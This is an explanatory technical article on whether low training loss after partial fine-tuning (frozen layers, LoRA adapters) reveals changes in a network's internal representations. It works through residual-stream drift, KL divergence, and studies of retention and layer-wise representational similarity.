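# Whether low training loss reveals changes in internal representations after partial fine-tuning

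## Partial fine-tuning, loss and internal representations

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. Partial fine-tuning updates only some of the network's parameters (the numbers adjusted in training, mostly weights) and freezes the rest. Engineers choose it because it takes less memory and storage than retraining the whole network, and often because they hope the frozen part will preserve the network's existing abilities. During fine-tuning, they monitor the training loss, which is the average error on the fine-tuning data. A low final loss, or outputs close to those of the original model, can easily seem to show how much the network changed internally, but whether they are good evidence depends on what they measure and on how changing some of the weights affects the rest of the network.

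### Layers and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers, f = fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁. The first layer turns the input, such as an image, into a list of numbers, each later layer turns the previous layer's list into a new one, and the last layer produces logits, a score for each possible answer. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, and the whole list is that layer's representation of the input. A layer of 4,096 neurons represents each input as a vector of 4,096 numbers. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, stacks these vectors into a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Comparing two networks at some layer means comparing two such tables made from the same inputs.

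Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding step turns each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, which works on every position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its result to that vector instead of replacing it. At any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the earlier layers. After the last block, an unembedding step turns the stream into logits, one per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those into probabilities.

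Each block adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays until a later block cancels it. A change in block 3's output therefore reaches block 4 and also reaches block 30 directly.

### Which parameters get trained

The simplest form of partial fine-tuning trains only some of the network's layers. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines it as choosing a subset S of the layers and minimising the loss on the new data over the parameters of the layers in S, while every other layer keeps its pre-trained values. Practitioners usually train only the last layer or the last few, on the reasoning that the network's features remain useful and only the step from features to answers needs to change.

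That reasoning holds for some kinds of new data and not others. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier on corrupted versions of the kind of picture it had learned from, training only the first block of layers beat training the whole network by almost 3% on average. When the new data instead contained unfamiliar subtypes of familiar categories (different vegetables under the label "vegetable"), training a middle block worked best. Training the last layer worked best when the features stayed the same but their relation to the labels changed. In one such test, Lee and colleagues reversed the label numbers, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. So there are good practical reasons to train the early layers and freeze the late ones, which leaves the most frozen layers downstream of a change.

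Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, *LoRA*, 2021), freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the output for an input x becomes W₀x + BAx (up to a constant scaling of the second term). If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. With rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they have 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original at the first step. Hu and colleagues report that the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model. They adapted only the attention layers. *LoRA Without Regret*, a later set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, got better results from adapting all layers and found that LoRA then matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and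 reasoning datasets.

A LoRA update can change a layer substantially even though it has few parameters. The rank limits how many independent directions the update BA can have, but not its size. Engineers can also merge BA into W₀ after training, and every entry of the matrix may then differ from its old value. A layer with a LoRA update therefore counts as a trained layer, even though the stored matrix W₀ did not change during training. The term "frozen layer" is best kept for a layer that still computes exactly the same function as before.

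### Same weights, different activations

Freezing a layer fixes the function it computes, but its activations can still change if its inputs do. For example, if a frozen neuron doubles its input, and training an earlier layer changes that input from 3 to 4, the neuron's activation rises from 6 to 8 while its weight stays the same.

*What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026) makes the distinction between isolated and exposed sets of frozen neurons central to choosing what to freeze. A set is isolated if no trained parameter feeds into it, so its activations for a given input don't change during training. A set is exposed if there are trained parameters upstream of it. Frozen neurons in transformers are usually exposed because they read from a residual stream that the trained layers write to.

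Drift here means the change in a layer's representation of the same input between the original model and the fine-tuned one. In a plain chain of layers, training only the last layer produces no drift in the layers beneath it, however much its weights change, provided that any running averages used to normalise activations are also frozen. Training only the first layer can produce drift in every layer, even though the other layers' weights stay the same. A list of which weights changed is therefore a poor guide to where drift occurred.

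### Fit, agreement and internal similarity

People who fine-tune a model may want to know whether it fits the new data, whether it still gives the same answers as the original, or whether it computes its answers in the same way. Each question requires a different comparison, though a low training loss can seem to answer all three. Training loss compares the model's outputs with the correct answers in the fine-tuning data and doesn't involve the original model. Output agreement measures how often the two models respond alike to the same inputs, whether or not they are correct. To compare representations, researchers take both models' activations at each layer and measure their similarity with a method such as CKA or Procrustes distance, which compares the geometry of the two sets of activations.

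Work on compressed models, which are meant to behave like the larger originals, has shown that a model can match the original's performance without giving the same answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) separates capability metrics, such as accuracy, from distance metrics, which include the share of answers that flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and compression flips ten right answers to wrong and ten wrong answers to right, its accuracy stays at 80% even though a fifth of its answers have flipped.

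During fine-tuning, lowering the loss can reduce agreement with the original model's outputs. If the original model gave the correct token a probability of 0.30, its loss on that token was 1.20 nats, and reducing the loss to 0.05 nats requires changing the output. Disagreement with the original on the fine-tuning data is therefore often the expected result of successful training. Agreement is more informative on inputs that the training was not supposed to affect.

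Aguilar's experiments show that how well a model fits its training data reveals little about its behavior on other inputs. Aguilar trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, on 150 invented facts under seven policies. All seven froze the attention layers, but they differed in which feed-forward weights, if any, they also froze. Recall of the new facts under fresh wording was between 0.987 and 0.994 for every policy. Retention, meaning performance on tasks the original model could already do, ranged from 0.356 to 0.511, compared with 0.577 for the original model and about 0.25 for guessing. The seven models could not have been ranked by retention from their recall of the new facts.

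A few studies measure fit, outputs and activations together. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tracks a model's training accuracy and the drift in its output distribution and layer 14 hidden state over 100 passes through the training data. It measures hidden-state drift by cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors), averaged over entities held out of training. This drift reached about 11% under ordinary fine-tuning, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. It levelled off near 5% with self-distillation, which also trains the model towards its own earlier outputs.

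### A loss of 0.05 nats

For language models and classifiers, the training loss is usually cross-entropy. The loss on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the training loss is the average over all tokens in the fine-tuning data. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A loss of 0.05 nats on one token means p = e^(−0.05), or about 0.951.

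Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and, to keep the sums short, that only four tokens are possible.

| Next token | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| Sydney | 0.040 | 0.001 |
| Melbourne | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Paris | 0.001 | 0.040 |

Both models have a loss of 0.05 nats here. The loss depends only on the probability of "Canberra", so it is the same however the remaining probability of 0.049 is spread over the other tokens. The original model's most likely mistake is a large Australian city, while the fine-tuned model's is a place in France.

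Top-choice agreement is the share of inputs on which both models give their highest probability to the same token. The two models must agree at this loss, because no other token can be more probable than one with a probability of 0.951.

KL divergence does detect the difference. It is the sum over all tokens of p ln(p/q), where p is a token's probability under the original model and q is its probability under the fine-tuned model. "Canberra" and "Melbourne" contribute nothing, since p and q are equal. "Sydney" adds 0.040 × ln 40, or about 0.148, and "Paris" subtracts 0.001 × ln 40, or about 0.004. The total is 0.144 nats, nearly three times the loss itself. KL is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The order of the models matters because each token's ln(p/q) is weighted by its probability under the original model.

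None of this makes KL a finer version of top-choice agreement. Take two tokens at 0.501 and 0.499 and swap the numbers. The top choice changes, and the KL divergence is about 0.000008 nats. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how the two relate across 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models. For a given model and body of text, the share of changed top choices grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. The multiplier varied fourfold across models and texts, though, so a KL figure from one setting doesn't convert into changed answers in another. (These were not fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning pushes outputs in a chosen direction, so the square-root rule may not carry over. The near-tie example doesn't depend on it.)

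A reported loss is also an average, so individual tokens may have very different losses. An average of 0.05 nats over 100 tokens could mean that the model gave each token a probability of 0.951. It could also mean that the model was nearly certain of 99 tokens and gave the last a probability of about 1 in 150, which is a loss of 5 nats. In both cases, 0.951 is the geometric mean of the probabilities.

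### From outputs back to internals

Every quantity in that example is computed from the network's outputs. Klabunde and colleagues call the similarity of outputs functional similarity, and the similarity of intermediate activations representational similarity. They state that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless differences in the final layer account for the whole gap, but that models with similar outputs may or may not have similar representations.

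The first half is close to plain logic. Feed the same input through two networks whose layers all produce identical activations, up to and including the last, and the outputs cannot differ. The exception about the final layer deserves attention in this context, because last-layer fine-tuning is exactly that case: different outputs on top of identical representations. For the other half, Elhage and colleagues supply a simple example. Rotate the residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and the model's behaviour is unchanged, although the activations have different values throughout. (Whether a rotation ought to count as an internal change is a fair question, and measures of similarity answer it differently.)

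Klabunde and colleagues add that similar outputs on one set of inputs don't even establish similar outputs in general. The inputs may have been easy, and models' outputs tend to differ more on unfamiliar ones.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove a version of the one-way relation in terms of information. They count two representations as similar when they contain the same information about the input, and as functionally similar for a task when they contain the same information about the correct answer. Similar representations are also functionally similar for any task whose correct answer is determined by the input. The converse fails because a task needs only part of the input. For example, two classifiers can distinguish cats from dogs equally well even if only one retains the background colour. The theorem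 concerns what an ideal final layer could extract from the representations, not what the actual final layers output, so it is not contradicted by last-layer fine-tuning, which changes the outputs but not the representations beneath them.

In theory, models with different internals can produce matching results. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found this in practice in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They trained RoBERTa, a modestly sized language model, on six classification tasks, once with LoRA and once by updating all the weights, and the two methods reached equivalent accuracy. They then compared the weight matrices by their singular vectors, the directions along which a matrix acts, ranked by strength. Full fine-tuning had made small adjustments to the original directions, while LoRA had often added strong new ones with little resemblance to any direction in the original matrix.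 The paper calls these new directions intruder dimensions.

This evidence is about weights, not yet about activations, but the new directions did affect how the models performed. When Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled them down after training, the models became markedly better again at predicting text like their original training data and lost very little accuracy on the new task. Much of the directions' effect on the models therefore hardly showed in their scores on the new task.

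## How training some layers changes what the other layers receive

The way drift passes through a transformer block fits on one line. Let h be the residual stream arriving at a block in the original model, g the function that the block computes, and d the drift already in the stream. The original block adds g(h). The fine-tuned block adds g′(h + d), where g′ is its function after training. The drift leaving the block is

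d + g′(h + d) − g(h)

A frozen block computes the same function before and after fine-tuning (g′ = g), so its output drifts only if its input does. When the input has drifted, the block passes that drift on and adds the change it causes in g(h). A trained block can introduce drift even when its input h is unchanged, because g′(h) can differ from g(h).

### The same output by three routes

A toy example can represent the residual stream as a single number. It starts at 10, and each of three blocks adds 10% of the number it reads, so the original model outputs 13.31. The target output in fine-tuning is 14.52. Training only block 1 until it adds 20% would produce this output, as would training only block 3 until it adds 20%. With adapters at every layer, each block might end up adding about 13.2%.

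| Blocks trained | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.00 | 12.10 | 13.31 |
| Block 1 only | 12.00 | 13.20 | 14.52 |
| Block 3 only | 11.00 | 12.10 | 14.52 |
| All three | 11.32 | 12.82 | 14.52 |

The fine-tuned models all give the same output, so they have the same loss. Training only block 1 causes a drift of 1.00, which the frozen blocks enlarge to 1.10 and then 1.21, because each takes a tenth of a larger number. Training only block 3 causes no drift until block 3 itself. Adapters cause some drift from the start, and it reaches the same 1.21 at the end. (Real blocks are nonlinear, and they may also shrink the drift they receive or cancel it before the output.)

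Engineers sometimes want drift in the frozen layers. Lee and colleagues, for example, retrained only the first block of an image classifier on corrupted pictures. The corruption had changed local detail but not what the pictures showed, so the retrained block could plausibly give the frozen layers input close to what they used to get from a clean picture, and the resulting drift would correct their response to the corrupted ones.

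### A free check on the measuring code

Activations before the first trained parameter must be identical in the two models, whatever the training loss, because the same functions compute them from the same input. Anyone measuring drift can therefore start with those layers, where the correct measurement is zero.

The match should be exact to the last bit if both models run on the same hardware with the same batches and numerical precision, and otherwise within rounding error. A larger difference means that the code is wrong or that training changed something upstream. The code may have left on dropout (which randomly zeroes activations during training), padded the two sets of texts differently, or compared block 6 of one model with block 7 of the other. If the code is right, the most likely cause is a change in the embeddings. Many language models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to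 turn the final stream into logits, so training "only the output layer" of such a model also changes its embeddings.

Zero drift everywhere, including after the trained layers, is suspicious too. With LoRA, it may mean the code loaded the original model without the adapters. Xia (2026), in *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, guarded against a version of this mistake by keeping the adapters active when testing what the fine-tuned models could still do.

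Past the first trained parameter, there is no such guarantee, since every later layer in a transformer is exposed to drift.

### Cutting the paths into a frozen core

Aguilar tested how much this exposure matters by removing it. VGG-8, a small convolutional image network, first learned to recognise 20 classes of object from the CIFAR-100 dataset, then to read the digits in photographs of house numbers. For the second task, Aguilar froze a core of 40% or 70% of the neurons and trained the rest. In half of the runs, Aguilar also cut every connection from a trainable neuron into the core, but kept the connections from the core to the trainable neurons so that they could still use the old features.

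Aguilar compared three ways of choosing which neurons belong in the core: random selection, an existing rule called DEFT, and a new score called removal-value. Removal-value is based on the size of a neuron's contribution, c, which is its root-mean-square activation multiplied by the norm of its outgoing weights. The score is Nc/(E − c), where N is the number of neurons in the layer and E is the sum of their contributions. Within a layer, this ranks the neurons by c.

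All the versions learned the new task about equally well, reading between 80% and 82% of the digits correctly. The table gives their accuracy on the old task, averaged over 20 transfers. Guessing among 20 classes would score 5%.

| Frozen core | Incoming paths open | Incoming paths cut |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, random | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| 40%, DEFT | 6.2% | 13.9% |
| 40%, removal-value | 6.7% | 18.5% |
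| 70%, random | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| 70%, DEFT | 5.1% | 52.1% |
| 70%, removal-value | 5.6% | 57.3% |

Freezing 70% of the neurons preserved almost no performance on the old task while the paths were open, even when Aguilar chose the neurons carefully. Cutting the paths raised old-task accuracy about tenfold for the two cores chosen by score.

The cut itself does some harm, because it removes inputs that the core used before training. A random core depends heavily on neurons outside it, which would explain why isolating it helped so little. Freezing a small core and making large changes around it can also do more damage than making small changes throughout the network. When Aguilar trained the whole network at a twentieth of the learning rate, with nothing frozen, it learned the digits equally well and kept 32.6% accuracy on the old task, more than with any of the 40% cores.

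A separate set of runs on the same pair of tasks included training only the final classifier. When Aguilar put the old classifier back, old-task accuracy was 62.8%, because the layers beneath it had not changed. But with the new classifier, the model identified only 34.8% of the digits correctly, compared with 93.7% after full fine-tuning, because training the classifier alone left too little of the model free to adapt.

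### Frozen neurons in a transformer

Engineers can't isolate a core this way in an ordinary transformer, because the residual stream still connects it to the other layers. Aguilar tried a partial cut in DINOv3, a vision transformer, removing the feed-forward connections into a frozen core while training the model to recognise three-dimensional shapes from point clouds. The model's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 0.728 before training to 0.044 with the cut and 0.030 without it.

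The language-model experiments therefore test which weights to freeze when the paths stay open. They use the 150 invented facts and the retention measure described earlier, which is the lowest score on three multiple-choice tests. With every weight of Qwen3-1.7B trainable, recall of the new facts was 0.988, but retention fell from 0.577 to 0.263, close to guessing. Freezing the attention layers left recall about the same and raised retention to 0.356. Also freezing a random 35.2% of the feed-forward weights raised retention to 0.426, and choosing those weights with the best scoring method Aguilar tried raised it to 0.511.

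Aguilar had set the learning rate high to stress-test retention. At half that rate, full fine-tuning of the same model gave a retention of 0.405, again with a recall of 0.990. The learning rate can therefore change how much a model forgets without changing its recall of the new facts.

Aguilar compared the inputs to frozen neurons before and after training to find out where the neurons' drift came from. Because the residual stream is a sum, the change in a neuron's input can be split by source. Attention accounted for 0.491 of the drift, trainable feed-forward neurons for 0.274, and other frozen neurons for 0.243. The weights of those other frozen neurons hadn't changed, but their outputs had, because their own inputs were different.

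If every other contribution had stayed the same, freezing attention should then have removed 43% of the drift, measured by its squared size. It reduced the loss of retention by 57% or 68%, depending on how the computer rounded the weight updates. Drift and retention are different quantities, so the figures need not match, but a larger reduction makes sense because when attention produces less drift, later layers also receive less and pass less on.

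### Drift-value

That breakdown requires a model that has already been trained. Drift-value is Aguilar's way of estimating beforehand which weights would cause the most disturbance if training changed them. Take a layer that computes y = Wx, and change the single weight Wᵢⱼ, which connects input j to output i, by a small amount δ. Output yᵢ then changes by δxⱼ. The current size of the weight doesn't enter into it. What counts is how active its input is and how strongly the rest of the computation amplifies a change in yᵢ. The score is

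πᵢⱼ = rᵢ² · E[xⱼ²]

where E[xⱼ²] is the average squared activation of input j, and rᵢ is the amplification between yᵢ and what the feed-forward layer finally writes to the stream. If two weights feed the same output, and their inputs have typical sizes of 3 and 0.5, their scores differ by a factor of 36. Aguilar freezes the weights with the highest scores and trains the others.

The formula assumes that training changes all weights by about the same amount and in unrelated directions, which is only roughly true. Computing the score takes only one forward pass over 12 short prompts, without labels or gradients. Weights chosen using random tokens instead of these prompts preserved retention just as well (0.503, against 0.500 with real text). About a third of the feed-forward weights account for roughly nine-tenths of the total score, so freezing that third should remove most of the expected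 disturbance.

On Qwen3-1.7B, freezing weights by drift-value gave a retention of 0.502, which was 0.076 higher than freezing the same number of weights at random, and it did better in all nine repetitions. It also beat random choice on average in each of the five other language models in the main comparison, by 0.029 to 0.152. The gain was usually about a third of the retention still missing after freezing attention. Empirical Fisher, an older score that ranks weights by the squared gradient of the loss, did about as well, with the 0.511 mentioned above. The experiments don't establish that drift-value is the best score, but they show that, for the same number of frozen weights, how well a model is protected depends heavily on where those weights are.

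### Drift by depth

Retention is an indirect sign of drift. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, measured drift directly from activations in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models. The models range from BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, to Pythia-6.9B, and include two that are not transformers. Billa passed the same 290 inputs through each model before and after training and compared the activations at seven depths, from a tenth of the way up to the last layer. The main measure was a version of Procrustes distance that is 0 for two representations that differ at most by a rotation and about 1.41 for unrelated ones. A line fitted through the seven values has a positive slope if drift tends to rise towards the output.

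The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs under standard training and −0.03 in the other. Researchers had noticed by 2020 that fine-tuning changed BERT's higher layers more. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) confirmed this and added that groups of examples with the same label largely kept their relative positions. Billa found the same pattern across many more models and training objectives.

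The "standard" runs behind the figure of 189 cover five training conditions, including LoRA at every layer and a frozen bottom half. The frozen-bottom runs make up a fifth of the total, and freezing those layers almost guarantees a rise towards the output. A positive slope also doesn't mean a steady rise. The table shows two cases from Billa's appendix, BERT-base trained on its original task of filling in hidden words and Pythia-160m trained on SimCSE. SimCSE is a contrastive objective, which rewards a model for giving similar vectors to two noisy copies of a sentence and different vectors to different sentences.

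| Model and training | Depth 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, all layers | 0.066 | 0.113 | 0.151 | 0.243 | 0.330 |
| BERT-base, bottom half frozen | 0.058 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.219 | 0.323 |
| BERT-base, LoRA at every layer | 0.043 | 0.089 | 0.122 | 0.206 | 0.308 |
| Pythia-160m, all layers | 0.132 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.14 | 0.571 |
| Pythia-160m, bottom half frozen | 0.046 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.166 | 0.394 |
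| Pythia-160m, LoRA at every layer | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.047 | 0.115 | 0.478 |

When all of Pythia's layers were trained, the middle layers drifted most, so far that their old and new representations had little in common. The last layer drifted only half as far. The fitted slope is still positive because the earliest layers changed so little. Measuring only the last layer would have missed most of the change.

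Both models have 12 layers, so depths 0.10 and 0.40 lie in the frozen half. In the frozen-bottom rows, the distances at those depths are not zero, as they would be under the identical-activations check if nothing earlier in the network had changed. Something upstream was still training, most likely the embeddings, since the condition freezes the bottom half of the layers and Billa treats embeddings as a separate group elsewhere. In BERT, the activations at depth 0.40 drifted 0.090 with the bottom half frozen, not much less than the 0.113 they drifted when those layers were free to train. Freezing also made almost no difference to drift at the last layer (0.323 against 0.330). In Pythia, however, it removed nearly all the drift in the middle of the network.

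Billa also tested how many layers of BERT-base need training by unfreezing them from the top down for 2,000 steps at a time. On the hidden-word task, training the top six of twelve layers was enough to bring the loss within 5% of full fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell from the loss whether the lower six were trained too. On SimCSE, only training the whole model got that close.

### Making every layer's update the same size

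Drift may rise towards the output only because later layers are closer to the loss and tend to receive larger gradients, so training changes their weights more. Billa tested this with an "equal-step control". After each training step, Billa rescaled every layer's update ΔW, without changing its direction, so that its size relative to the layer's weights, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, was exactly 0.001. If unequal update sizes fully explained the rise, it should disappear under this control.

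Billa ran the control on five transformers with four objectives each, and the positive slope disappeared in some models but not in others. Three of the models (BERT-base, OPT-125m and GPT-2 medium) have sequential blocks, where the feed-forward layer receives the stream after attention has added to it. Their slopes stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases and became steeper in eight of those. For next-word prediction in OPT-125m, the slope rose from 0.208 to 0.296. Pythia-160m and CodeGen-350M have parallel blocks, where attention and feed-forward layers receive the same stream and their results are added together. Their slopes stayed clearly positive in only two of eight cases, both in CodeGen, and turned negative in all four contrastive cases.

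The small models' ordering reversed in the larger models, so the results don't support the conclusion that block design determines the slope. For next-word prediction under the control, the slope was 0.099 in OPT-1.3B and 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B, whereas it was zero in Pythia-160m. One larger model of each kind is too few to establish a trend.

Representations can still drift when the slope under the control is flat. When Pythia-160m was trained normally on next-word prediction, the distance at depth 0.40 was 0.088. Under the control it was 0.956, while the last layer reached only 0.479. The control had forced large updates on layers that ordinary training barely changes, so the distance peaked in the middle layers.

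The control equalises how much each layer changes but not how much drift it receives. The last block still receives the drift passed on by all the earlier blocks. Where the slope survives the control, unequal update sizes cannot be its only cause. The slope could come from something about the layers themselves, as Billa suggests, or partly from drift accumulating along the stream, and the control does not distinguish between these explanations.

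### Instruction-tuned models up to 32 billion parameters

Billa trained models on Wikipedia text, and none learned to follow instructions. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares the published base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2, a family of open language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. These models were not partially fine-tuned, but the comparison shows whether the depth profile carries over to larger models and more typical training.

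In the 64-layer OLMo2-32B, the two versions' representations stay similar through most of the network and differ more near the output. CKA between them stays above 0.98 up to layer 56, then falls to about 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between their average activations is below 1 for most of the network, then climbs past 12 within the last five layers. This jump looks more dramatic than the fall in CKA, probably partly because activations in both versions grow much larger near the output. The same proportional change therefore produces a larger distance there, whereas CKA ignores overall scale.

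Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models and recorded how far the attention weights moved. In OLMo2-13B, the change was roughly twice as large in the last layer as in the early ones. They suggest this is because the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens as it travels back through the network. Billa's control was built to test this explanation, and the results suggest that it accounts for part of the pattern, with the size of that part depending on the model and on what it is learning.

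The layers that drift most are not necessarily the best ones to train. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five segments and put LoRA adapters in only some of them. On a set of school mathematics problems, OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% with adapters in a single segment that was neither first nor last, compared with 28% with adapters at every layer. Models with adapters in only the first or last segment did worse than those with adapters at every layer, scoring 22% against 27% in one test on OLMo2-13B and 13.5% against 19% in another on OLMo2-1B.

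Adapters in the middle of a model can change what the frozen layers above them receive, but this seems to have done little harm in OLMo2-13B. Zhao and colleagues measured the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token) on text from an instruction-following test. It was 14.53 in the original model, 14.54 with adapters in two middle segments, and 14.70 with adapters everywhere, which is an increase of only about 0.012 nats per token over the original. Compared with the near-total forgetting in VGG-8 and Qwen3-1.7B, this small change suggests that how much drift reaches a frozen layer, and whether it matters there, depends on the training.

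### Adapters at every layer

Xia's experiments with CLIP show that two such outcomes can differ greatly even when performance on the new task doesn't reveal it. CLIP matches pictures with text using an image encoder and a text encoder. It recognises a category by checking whether a picture's vector is close to the vector for the category's name. Xia adapted the image encoder to two new tasks, either by updating all of its weights or by adding LoRA to its attention layers, and used the same four learning rates for both methods.

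Full fine-tuning reached 91.20% accuracy at classifying pet breeds, and LoRA reached 91.91%, each at its best learning rate. Xia then tested both models on CIFAR-100 images without training them on those categories. The original model had scored 60.22%, while the LoRA model scored 51.91% and the fully fine-tuned model scored 5.01%. Fine-tuning didn't change the text encoder, so the drops must have come from the image encoder. The text encoder still produced the vectors that had matched the old image encoder, but the new image encoder's vectors no longer lay near the right ones.

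LoRA reduced the internal change without preventing it. At the highest learning rate on the pet task, the last layer's attention over the picture narrowed by 20.3% under full fine-tuning and by 11.5% under LoRA, as measured by entropy. On satellite images, LoRA slightly widened the spread of attention on average at every learning rate. A small change under LoRA can also mean that the adapters have not learned the task yet. At the lowest learning rate, LoRA kept nearly all of CLIP's original ability but got only 19.13% of the pets right. This may also explain the small LoRA distances in Billa's runs, which used one learning rate for every method.

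## How hidden layers can change while the output stays the same

A hidden layer's representations can drift without changing the output. The smallest network in which this can happen has two linear layers with no activation function between them. The first layer turns an input x into a hidden representation h = W₁x, and the second turns h into the output y = W₂h.

### Two linear layers

If fine-tuning trains both layers, it can change h without changing any output. Take any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden representation becomes Qh, but the output is

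W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

exactly as before, for every input. Suppose there are two hidden units, W₂ = (1, 2), and some input gives h = (4, 3). The output is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Now let Q double the first unit and halve the second. Then h becomes (8, 1.5), W₂ becomes (0.5, 4), and the output is 4 + 6 = 10 again.

With W₂ frozen at (1, 2), the same change to h would give 8 + 3 = 11, because the second layer can no longer compensate. The output stays the same only if W₂h′ = W₂h, where h′ is the new hidden representation. Writing the drift as d = h′ − h, this means

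W₂d = 0

so the drift must lie in the null space of W₂, the set of directions that W₂ multiplies to zero. Here (2, −1) is one such direction. Adding it to h gives (6, 2), and 6 + 4 is still 10.

The dimension of the null space is the number of hidden units minus the number of independent outputs. A layer with 100 hidden units and 10 independent outputs therefore has 90 dimensions in which h can change by any amount without affecting the output. With 100 independent outputs, there would be no such dimensions.

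If W₁ is the frozen layer instead, h cannot drift, because it lies below the only trained layer.

These conditions apply when the outputs must match exactly. In practice, people accept outputs that nearly match, so the hidden layer can change more. If W₂ shrinks vectors in some direction to a hundredth of their length, a hidden-layer change of length 5 in that direction changes the output by only 0.05.

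### Whether training uses the freedom

Hidden activations could drift within the null space of W₂ without changing the output, but training may not cause such drift. In this small network, plain gradient descent with W₂ frozen never does. The gradient of the loss with respect to W₁ is W₂ᵀexᵀ, where e is the gradient with respect to the output, so every change to h is a combination of the rows of W₂. Those rows are perpendicular to the null space. Therefore, if the output for some input returns to its original value, h does too.

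Unlike gradient descent, other optimisers can move the hidden units in directions that don't affect the output. Suppose fine-tuning on one example must raise the output from 10 to 15. Gradient descent moves the two hidden units in the ratio 1 : 2, from (4, 3) to (5, 5). Adam, a common optimiser, scales each weight's step by the size of that weight's recent gradients, so it moves both units by about the same amount, to roughly (5.67, 4.67). Both representations give an output of 15 because they differ only along (2, −1), a direction that W₂ maps to zero. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all trained weights, can also cause drift along this direction, because the drift doesn't change the loss.

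With nonlinear layers, the directions in which a hidden representation can move without affecting the output vary from input to input. Even under plain gradient descent, an update made for one input can therefore move another input's representation without changing its output.

### Four classes of solution

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every pair of weight matrices that minimises the training error of a two-layer linear network when both layers can vary. It groups these pairs into four overlapping classes by what else they minimise. In the table, the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, and the hidden similarities are the dot products between the hidden representations of each pair of training inputs.

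| Class | What the weights minimise besides training error | Hidden similarities |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing else | Almost unrestricted |
| Least-squares | Size of the combined matrix W₂W₁ | Almost unrestricted |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Fixed by the training data |

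Braun and colleagues show how freely "almost unrestricted" representations can vary, using a task in which the network places items in a hierarchy. They found a solution that performs as well as any other but whose hidden representations form the shape of an elephant when plotted. In the two minimum-norm classes, the hidden representations can still rotate or reflect, but the similarities between them depend only on the training data. They call such representations task-specific and the others task-agnostic.

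Test error depends only on the product W₂W₁, and Q cancels out of that product, so low error on new data doesn't favour task-specific representations. Robustness to input noise also depends only on W₂W₁, and is greatest when that product is as small as possible.

Robustness to noise in the weights restricts the hidden layer. Random errors in W₂ are multiplied by h, and errors in W₁ pass through W₂. If the two noise levels are scaled suitably, the expected squared error in the output is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of h and W₂. In the example, h = (4, 3) and W₂ = (1, 2) give 25 + 5 = 30, while the rescaled pair, (8, 1.5) and (0.5, 4), gives 66.25 + 16.25 = 82.5. The two networks have the same output without noise, but weight noise causes 2.75 times as much expected squared error in the second.

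The lowest possible total for an output of 10 is 20, and it requires h and W₂ to be the same vector, of length √10, pointing in any direction, so the representation is fixed except for rotation. Freezing W₂ at (1, 2) also removes the freedom to rotate, because the smallest h that gives 10 is then (2, 4). A test that adds noise to the weights could therefore reveal something about a hidden layer that accuracy on clean data cannot, but the theorem describes only the most robust solutions, which a training run may not reach.

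Braun and colleagues also let the weights drift randomly among solutions that compute the same function. A linear decoder fitted to the starting representation soon stopped working. A monitoring tool built on the original model's activations could fail in the same way after fine-tuning, even if the outputs had not changed.

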